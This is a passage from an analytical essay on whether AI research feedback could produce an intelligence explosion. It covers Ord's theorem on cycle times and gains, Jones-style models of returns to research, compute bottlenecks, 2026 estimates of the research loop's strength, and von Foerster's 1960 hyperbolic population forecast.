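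A former Intel employee, whom Yudkowsky calls Jed, disagreed in the comments that the computers mattered so little. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find and fix them with physically realistic simulations. Better simulations also let them use smaller safety margins. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he assumed they would have no effect on the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, because improving it takes a lot of physical experimentation that would not go much faster.

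Jed's estimates come from memory rather than measurement, but they are more useful to the debate than Yudkowsky's guess because they split the research into parts. More computing power greatly sped up one part of chip development but had little effect on another. A research cycle that includes both can't get much shorter than the part that computing power barely affects. Another commenter made the related point that faster design would have limited benefit because chip factories are so expensive.

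Hanson objected more generally that recursion need not accelerate growth. He understood it as a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next, and pointed out that such loops exist without any acceleration. He also called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it omits the usual elements of even the simplest economic growth models. Yudkowsky replied that he used recursion in a narrower sense, to mean replacing progress that depends on time with progress that depends on the level already reached. He agreed that the result need not be explosive and could stall for a very long time if the output stopped rising. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A compiler that optimises itself gets faster once, but running it on itself again changes nothing. On this reading, Hanson is right that a loop alone is very little evidence of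 accelerating growth, which depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes.

### Ord's theorem

Ord turned those two quantities into an exact condition in August 2026. He starts by observing that no real feedback is instantaneous. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker picks up the loudspeaker's sound about a tenth of a second late, so the howl of feedback rises in steps. Listeners don't notice steps that short, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. A round of AI research may last months or years, which is long enough for the steps to matter.

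Let A be the level of machine intelligence again, and A_n its value after n rounds of research. Suppose each round adds an amount that depends on the level reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If each round lasts a year and raises the level A by f(A) = A², a level that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the first five rounds, and about 10 trillion after the sixth. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², starts from the same level and becomes infinite after one year. With rounds, the level is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have finished and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any f as long as the rounds keep the same length. Even with f(A) = e^A, the level grows as a tower of exponentials that gains one exponential each year, but it never becomes infinite.

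The conclusion also holds if research progresses continuously instead of in discrete steps. Ord considers a smooth equation in which the current speed of progress depends on the level a fixed time earlier, say one year. The levels during each year then determine the speed throughout the next. If those levels are finite, the speed is finite too, so the level stays finite for another year, and the same reasoning applies to every later year.

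For an asymptote, the rounds have to get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth round, its cycle time, which Ord calls the generation time. His theorem states that the level diverges at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

1. The cycle times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... have a finite sum.
2. The gains from the rounds have an infinite sum.

Ord's Zeno condition is that the cycle times have a finite sum, and his boundlessness condition is that the gains have an infinite sum. The level has a vertical asymptote exactly when both hold. If the cycle times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, so the level is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, the level stays bounded however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and the level passes any given value after finitely many of them,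 and so before that date.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as some cases with a first round of one year show.

| Cycle times | Gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year every time | each round adds the square of the level | finite at every date |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | each round adds 1 | diverges after 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | each round multiplies A by 2^A | finite at every date |
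| 1, 1/2^1.01, 1/3^1.01, ... | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | diverges after about 101 years |

In the third case, the gains are very large, but the cycle times shrink slightly too slowly to produce a vertical asymptote. In the fourth, the cycle times shrink slightly faster, and the level goes to infinity in finite time even though the gains dwindle. The boundary between shrinking too slowly and shrinking fast enough involves the same chain of logarithms as the blow-up condition for smooth growth.

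In an earlier argument about Good's explosion, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence might approach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already required each machine to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount. This requirement is stronger than necessary for Ord's theorem, since gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also have an infinite sum. But it can't produce an asymptote unless the cycles also shrink, because fixed gains with fixed cycle times produce only a straight line.

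The theorem sorts curves by what happens at infinity, which is a poor guide to how alarming they are. The curve in the table's first case never diverges, yet people living through it would have far more to fear than from the diverging curve in the second case. The first curve passes a trillion in year six, while the second has risen by only 25 when less than two seconds remain of the two years.

The same effect appears in Solomonoff's model with more realistic quantities. In his smooth equation, each new machine immediately starts lowering the price of the next. If the community instead buys machines once a year and prices respond a year later, the asymptote disappears and the explosion is delayed by a few years. With R = 0.1, the community is about 8 times its original size in year 11, when the smooth equation would make it infinite. It is 47 times its original size in year 13 and 1.5 million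 times in year 15.

### Cycle time and doubling time

People who follow AI progress usually report doubling times, and these cannot stand in for cycle times. If a round takes time T and multiplies the level by a factor m, the doubling time during that round is

D = T/log₂(m)

where log₂(m) is the number of doublings in the round. A loop that takes one second and doubles the level has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

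If each round lasts one year and adds the square of the level, the successive doubling times are 1, 0.63, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 years. After the second round, the doubling time roughly halves every year. On a hyperbola it halves with every doubling, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Here it halves only with every round, and each round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, so the doublings in each round still take a full year. There can't be an asymptote unless the rounds also shrink, though an observer who saw only the doubling times, and not the length of a round, might well predict one.

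Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and reinforcement learning follows it. These reports could not show whether there will be an asymptote, because the condition on cycle times, like the blow-up condition, covers every future round.

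### Real cycles and their minimum length

The loops that might feed AI progress vary enormously in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Better pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. New chip designs for existing factories and changes that a model makes to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fall between these extremes.

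The shortest loop, in which a model redesigns its own scaffold, has limited room for improvement because a scaffold is a small part of what makes a model good at research. Ord expects that a model that kept redesigning its scaffold would improve somewhat and then stop improving, because the model inside would be the same. The total gain would be finite, like that of the self-optimising compiler. Loops with more room for improvement involve training runs, experiments or manufacturing, which take longer, so the short scaffold loop doesn't show that cycle times are already close to zero.

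Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time taken by any of the important loops can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. He discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each generation of AI systems makes the next one slightly quicker to train. If this could continue forever, the cycle times might have a finite sum. Eth and Davidson do not claim that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. He has no measurements of the loops' minimum times, but his argument doesn't depend on their exact values, since any minimum above zero rules out an asymptote.

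If three months of each two-year cycle in Yudkowsky's series were physical work that faster computers could not speed up, the other 21 months would shrink as before, but no cycle could take less than three months.

| Doubling | Cycle time with no minimum (years) | Cycle time with three fixed months (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1.13 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.47 |
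| Fifth | 0.125 | 0.36 |
| Tenth | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Total for all ten | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The two series look alike for the first few cycles. If an analyst saw only the first three cycles of the second series and assumed that each later one would shrink in the same proportion as the third, they would predict an asymptote in year 4.9. At that point the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start. Afterwards the cycle time settles at three months, and speed multiplies by 16 every year. On a logarithmic axis, the line bends upward for about five years and then becomes straight again, but much steeper.

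Ord describes a similar course in four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As machines take over, research cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at machine pace. Finally, the level of intelligence approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens. He assumes that each cycle multiplies the level by a constant factor. If each cycle adds only a constant amount, growth in the third phase is linear, and if the factor keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential even when cycle length is fixed.

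Any fixed minimum removes the asymptote, but its length greatly affects how quickly the machines improve. With a minimum of one day per cycle instead of three months, Yudkowsky's machines would follow the original series closely until almost the end of year 4, then double their speed about once a day. About five weeks later, they would be a trillion times as fast. Ord considers a milder case in which AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the curve. Each year would still bring a decade of human-paced progress, which he thinks would be enough to create many of the dangers of an explosion.

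## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

In Yudkowsky's series and Solomonoff's model, a given amount of research doubles computing power, however many doublings came before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found instead that steady progress took more and more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI research follows the same pattern, its growth rate could fall even after machines take it over, and the fourth premise would fail.

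### Jones's equation for the growth of ideas

Jones had put this pattern into an equation in 1995, and most recent models of the research feedback start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once A has risen fourfold.

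With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls forever. It stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by arguing that better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

### AI researchers in place of human ones

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that a unit of computing power can do. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as humans, and that the computing power available to run them, C, is fixed. The number of AI researchers is then C times A. Ord substitutes this for L:

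dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

In this model, efficiency (A) follows the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the proportional growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides that rate by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, efficiency goes to infinity at a finite date.

The table shows how long efficiency takes to reach various multiples of its starting level. In every case, the initial growth rate would double efficiency in six months if that rate stayed constant.

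| Efficiency, compared with the start | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 (r = 1.3) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.45 years | 0.5 years | 0.56 years |
| 32 times | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,024 times | 2.1 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| 1 million times | 2.37 years | 10 years | 149 years |
| infinite | 2.40 years | never | never |

The first doubling takes only about five weeks longer in the slowest case than in the fastest, so an observer would have trouble telling which case applied.

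Many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort and is called the return to research below. Like the returns exponent, the ratio has its threshold at 1, but the two are different numbers. In the first case, λ/β is 2 and the returns exponent is 1.3. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, λ/β would still be 2, but the returns exponent would be 1.1 and the asymptote would be 7.2 years away instead of 2.4. The ratio is easier to estimate than the exponent, and it shows which side of the threshold growth is on, but it isn't enough to date the asymptote.

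The model describes efficiency, not intelligence. As A rises, the same computing power runs more copies of an equally able researcher, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes an odd implication, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But that holds only if large numbers of copies can do the work. If some problems need a better researcher, the model overestimates the gains from efficiency and leaves out gains in intelligence.

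### Estimates of the return to research

We can use the equation to estimate the return to research from a past period in which efficiency grew at a steady rate. The return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected studies of how quickly better software cut the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. Training efficiency for image recognition doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It doubled every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though those studies were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, it doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running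 a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, modelled the same feedback in more detail. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the return for chess software in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli compares all of these with his own.

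| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

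Only one range lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that it and the report by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Both parts of the ratio are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly gains in language-model efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for all stages of development combined. If research effort tripled each year, the return would be about 0.37 on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest. The growth of research effort depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts staff, which he estimates grows about 2.4-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips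 used for experiments, which multiply faster. An estimate based only on staff credits researchers with progress that the extra chips made possible, so it overstates what additional researchers could achieve with the existing chips.

Tadepalli's main efficiency figure comes from the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, he estimates that software accounts for a gain of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. He combines this figure with three estimates from training, the lowest of which is about 9% a year. The efficiency data cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff data start in late 2022.

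He adds a second condition, that AI systems must take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will hold back the rest. To estimate the pace, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do. The human share doesn't reach zero at any finite level of technology, but growth can still diverge if the share shrinks fast enough. His central estimate of the return for this condition is 3.45, which is above 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether a model can do it, which is doubtful for research that takes judgement.

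Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 combinations of values that Tadepalli drew at random from his ranges. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

All of these estimates treat software on its own. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also let progress in one field of research help others, and let higher economic output pay for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula for such feedback loops, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a strength of 0.4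 would together exceed the threshold of 1. But the economic loops are slower, because data centres have to be built before the extra money can speed up research. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. The equations behind the six-year date also have no minimum cycle time, so the date is better read as a forecast of very fast growth than of an infinite quantity.

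### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the new researchers may have no chips to run their experiments on.

Economists measure how well researchers can make up for scarce chips with the elasticity of substitution, the σ of the earlier formula for automated tasks. In the standard formula, with equal weights, K for the computing power used in experiments and L for the number of researchers, research effort is

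F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0 this becomes the smaller of K and L, and when σ is 1 it becomes the square root of KL. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and only L grows.

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| no limit | 1 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, researchers and chips are complements, and adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that explosive growth then requires β to be negative, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. They think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, explosive growth requires λ > β, as before. When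 σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the weight of researchers in the formula. With a weight of one half, the diverging case in the earlier table (λ = 0.6, β = 0.3) would become an ordinary exponential.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58. That would mean researchers can easily make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

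Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts only experiments near the scale of the latest models. Those models keep growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

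The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This fixes the number of large experiments, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, and only changes in the ratio would bias the results, but such a large gap shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about this ratio. The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating computing prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89,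 which is below the threshold of 1.

Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around the bottleneck, because better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs. This works if small experiments are informative. If experiments have to be near the scale of the latest model, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them, because they improve the experiments and the latest model equally. Researchers would need to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

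Some algorithms also improve results only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues analysed a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. If that power stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it had been fixed, they would have had a reason to look for other methods, and we can't tell from the historical record how many they would have found.

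### Research history and human evolution

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs fast growth to continue over a very long range, and that its advocates have given too little evidence that growth would last that long. One of his main examples of diminishing returns comes from Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that growth can stall at whichever component is hardest to improve, that physical resources are limited, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

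The chip example is weaker than it looks. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort. Over the same period of roughly four decades, transistor density doubled about 20 times, so the return to research was about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Ideas did get harder to find, but so slowly that growth would have diverged in Jones's model if each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers. The number of human researchers didn't grow that way, but the number of AI researchers running on the chips might. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger, since new chips also need factories and physical experiments.

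*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* raises a different objection to the evidence from Bloom and colleagues. Research on one product can keep getting harder while research as a whole doesn't, because companies drop the product and start on a new one with more room for improvement. If the same is true of AI, falling returns on one kind of model need not continue after a switch to another, provided new kinds turn up often enough.

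Thorstad's point about modest gains in performance also depends on the scale. In chess, a steady gain in Elo points for each doubling of computing power is an exponential gain in playing strength. But he claims only that nobody has shown growth will continue, not that it will slow down, and most of the ranges in the table of estimates include values below 1.

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the history of science is poor evidence of what abler researchers would achieve, because human brains stayed much the same while science advanced. It shows what happens when equally able researchers work on harder and harder problems. For the returns on better minds, he turned to evolution. The brains of human ancestors grew to roughly three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years. Natural selection is slow and works without foresight,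 yet it didn't need exponentially more time for each further step. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that returns on improving intelligence did not fall steeply on the way from apes to humans, and he saw no reason why they should start to fall just above the human level.

But evolution may have kept going for other reasons. If intelligence became more valuable as groups grew and competition within them increased, natural selection would have favoured it more strongly, which could have hidden a rise in the difficulty of each step. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees also comes from knowledge that people pass on through language. A modest change in the brain may have had a large effect by making this possible, but that could only happen once. Yudkowsky is right that Jones's equation leaves out better minds, but his evidence only covers intelligence up to human level, and it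 comes from natural selection, which didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these arguments by asking how much a more capable model adds to research today. They multiply three quantities. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

1. The return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
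2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. The ECI points gained from better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the gain in efficiency. A doubling of efficiency is then worth about 4.5 points.

The second quantity must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

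To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

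The fourfold gain is probably too high. The staff estimated it themselves, and it concerns human work, only one of the inputs to research. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a strength of only 0.14 to 0.28.

The first quantity, the return to research, matters just as much. If it were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8% per point, and the 9% from Anthropic's survey would exceed it. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends on choosing a return of 1 from a wide range of published values. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it is more useful for showing what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

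They also think the loop is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

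A strength above 1 might not last. If AI can speed up only one of two time-consuming steps in training, progress accelerates only until the other step limits it, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary bursts of growth, and they think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy.

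Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, finds a larger shortfall. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help eventually, but assumes they will still face diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also gives more weight to OpenAI's records of real research tasks than to benchmarks, and notes that Anthropic reported no research tasks that its AI completed entirely on its own.

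If Naam's factor applies to the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. With their other values, that corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 ECI points. This is close to the lower end of METR's survey, so Naam's estimate is not an outlier. Much of the gap between the two judgements could come from how far one trusts Anthropic's staff to judge their own productivity. Both judgements describe the loop as it was in 2026. If the return to research is 1, the next five ECI points would have to slightly more than double research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

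## What a vertical asymptote means, and the case of world population

If the research loop became strong enough to sustain itself, several of the equations described so far would go to infinity at a finite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone who works on such models believes this would happen in reality. They typically expect an equation to stop holding before its asymptote, as Solomonoff expected of his.

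### How to read an infinity in a model

An equation for growth works only while the things it leaves out don't matter much. Solomonoff's equations leave out the time it takes to build a chip factory. That time matters little while computing power doubles every four years, but it would matter a great deal if computing power doubled every four hours. As the predicted level approaches infinity, some omission of this kind must make the equation fail.

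The model must therefore break down before the date of the asymptote, however well it has worked until then. Something outside the equation has to take over, but the mathematics doesn't show what that will be, how much earlier it will happen, or whether growth will slow a little or stop altogether. Ord notes that physicists often treat infinities as signs of where a model must break down and new behaviour must begin.

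In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in his 2018 series, Ed Felten pointed out that a literal singularity requires doubling times that shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and he thought that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time.

Felten's conclusion is sound, but he overstates both of his reasons. Solomonoff and Moravec had published theories with this behaviour, whatever one thinks of their assumptions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the second point in the comments. He wrote that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The doubling time therefore fell from about 69,000 years to 70. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the useful question was whether they have room to reach 10% or 100% a year,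 which most people would count as a singularity even if the curve flattened afterwards.

A model with an asymptote can also describe a large rise well. For example, a hyperbola that starts at 1 and diverges after ten years reaches 10 with a year to go, 100 with five weeks to go and 1,000 with less than four days to go. If real progress left the curve only in those last four days, the model would have correctly described a thousandfold rise, but only a doubling if progress left the curve after five years. Ord counts a hyperbola as successful if it fits a substantial part of the climb better than equally simple curves do and explains why growth keeps speeding up. How much of the climb it fits is an empirical question in each case, and we can check it for world population.

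### A date for an infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The three were researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they published the paper in the journal *Science*.

Their argument starts from a population's growth rate, births minus deaths per person per year, which they called the population's productivity. In most species crowding lowers this rate, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. In the usual model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. That curve had fitted populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

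People can communicate and cooperate, though. Von Foerster and colleagues pictured a population so closely linked that it acts as a single player in a game against nature. Each extra person could make this coalition more versatile and improve everyone's living conditions, so the growth rate, a, would rise with the number of people, N:

a = a0 N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants. Because the population grows by aN each year, dN/dt = a0 N^(1+1/k), which is the familiar power law with r = 1 + 1/k. Its solution has the form N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where t0 is the date of the asymptote and K is another constant. They fitted t0, K and k to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, after discarding estimates that they suspected of merely repeating others:

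N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The growth rate was introduced as a weak function of the population N, but with k at 0.99 it is almost exactly proportional to N. The value of r is just above 2, so each doubling takes about half of the time left before the asymptote.

A good fit supports the equation more than the explanation for it. The data don't measure communication or cooperation, and other mechanisms produce much the same curve. For example, an economist might say that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Which mechanism is right matters when growth stops following the curve, because each one breaks down differently.

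The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either side. That margin covers errors in fitting the curve but not the chance that the equation stops holding. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. TIME (1960) reported that he didn't really expect the human race to breed itself to infinity.

He and his colleagues argued that something had to change before their formula reached infinity in 2026, and they wanted it to be the birth rate. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut births by about half, to a little over two children per family. They did not expect hunger to limit the population, because technology had fed its growth for more than 100 generations and they saw no reason why it should fail in the next three. People would instead be "squeezed to death". By their formula, there would be one person for every square metre of land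 about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to Science, using phrases such as "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The three defended their mathematics vigorously, and their forecast held up well for a generation. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay for Science in which the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper. He found that hyperbolic growth did consistently better than demographers' conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

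The formula's values at later dates can be set against the recorded population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions, approximate) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

In 1975, fifteen years after publication, the formula's figure was too low by about an eighth. In 2000 it was too high by about an eighth, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), which marked the arrival of the predicted day, cited the latest available United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion people.

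### How population left the curve

The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The total didn't fall below the formula's prediction until about 1993, because in 1963 population was growing about one and a half times as fast as the formula's 1.55%, and the formula's rate didn't pass 2.3% until 1984. So for two decades world population could stay near a curve that accelerates towards infinity, even though its own growth rate had stopped rising.

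Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the formula still worked, although the growth rate had shown the end of the acceleration a quarter of a century earlier. A chart of levels is slow to show such a change in any quantity that has recently run ahead of its trend.

Population growth slowed because fertility fell, not because of famine or a shortage of space. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual explanations for the fall: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, the move to cities, and changing choices about family size. Growth had not reached its biological limit either. If every couple raised six children to adulthood, the population would triple each generation, growing about 4% a year. Von Foerster and colleagues had left out the possibility that people who could support more children would decide not to have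 them. They wanted governments to lower birth rates with measures such as heavy taxes on large families, but fertility fell for many other reasons.

Biology would have ended the hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway. Even with six surviving children per couple, population would have kept up with the formula's growth rate only until about 2002. Children take years to grow up and have children of their own, so population growth has a minimum cycle time, as AI research does.

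In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined population growth using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the reciprocal of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. He found that a fast hyperbola fits only the three centuries before 2000.

| Period | Type of growth | Asymptote if it had continued |
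|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | none |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | gradually faster than exponential | year 3130 |
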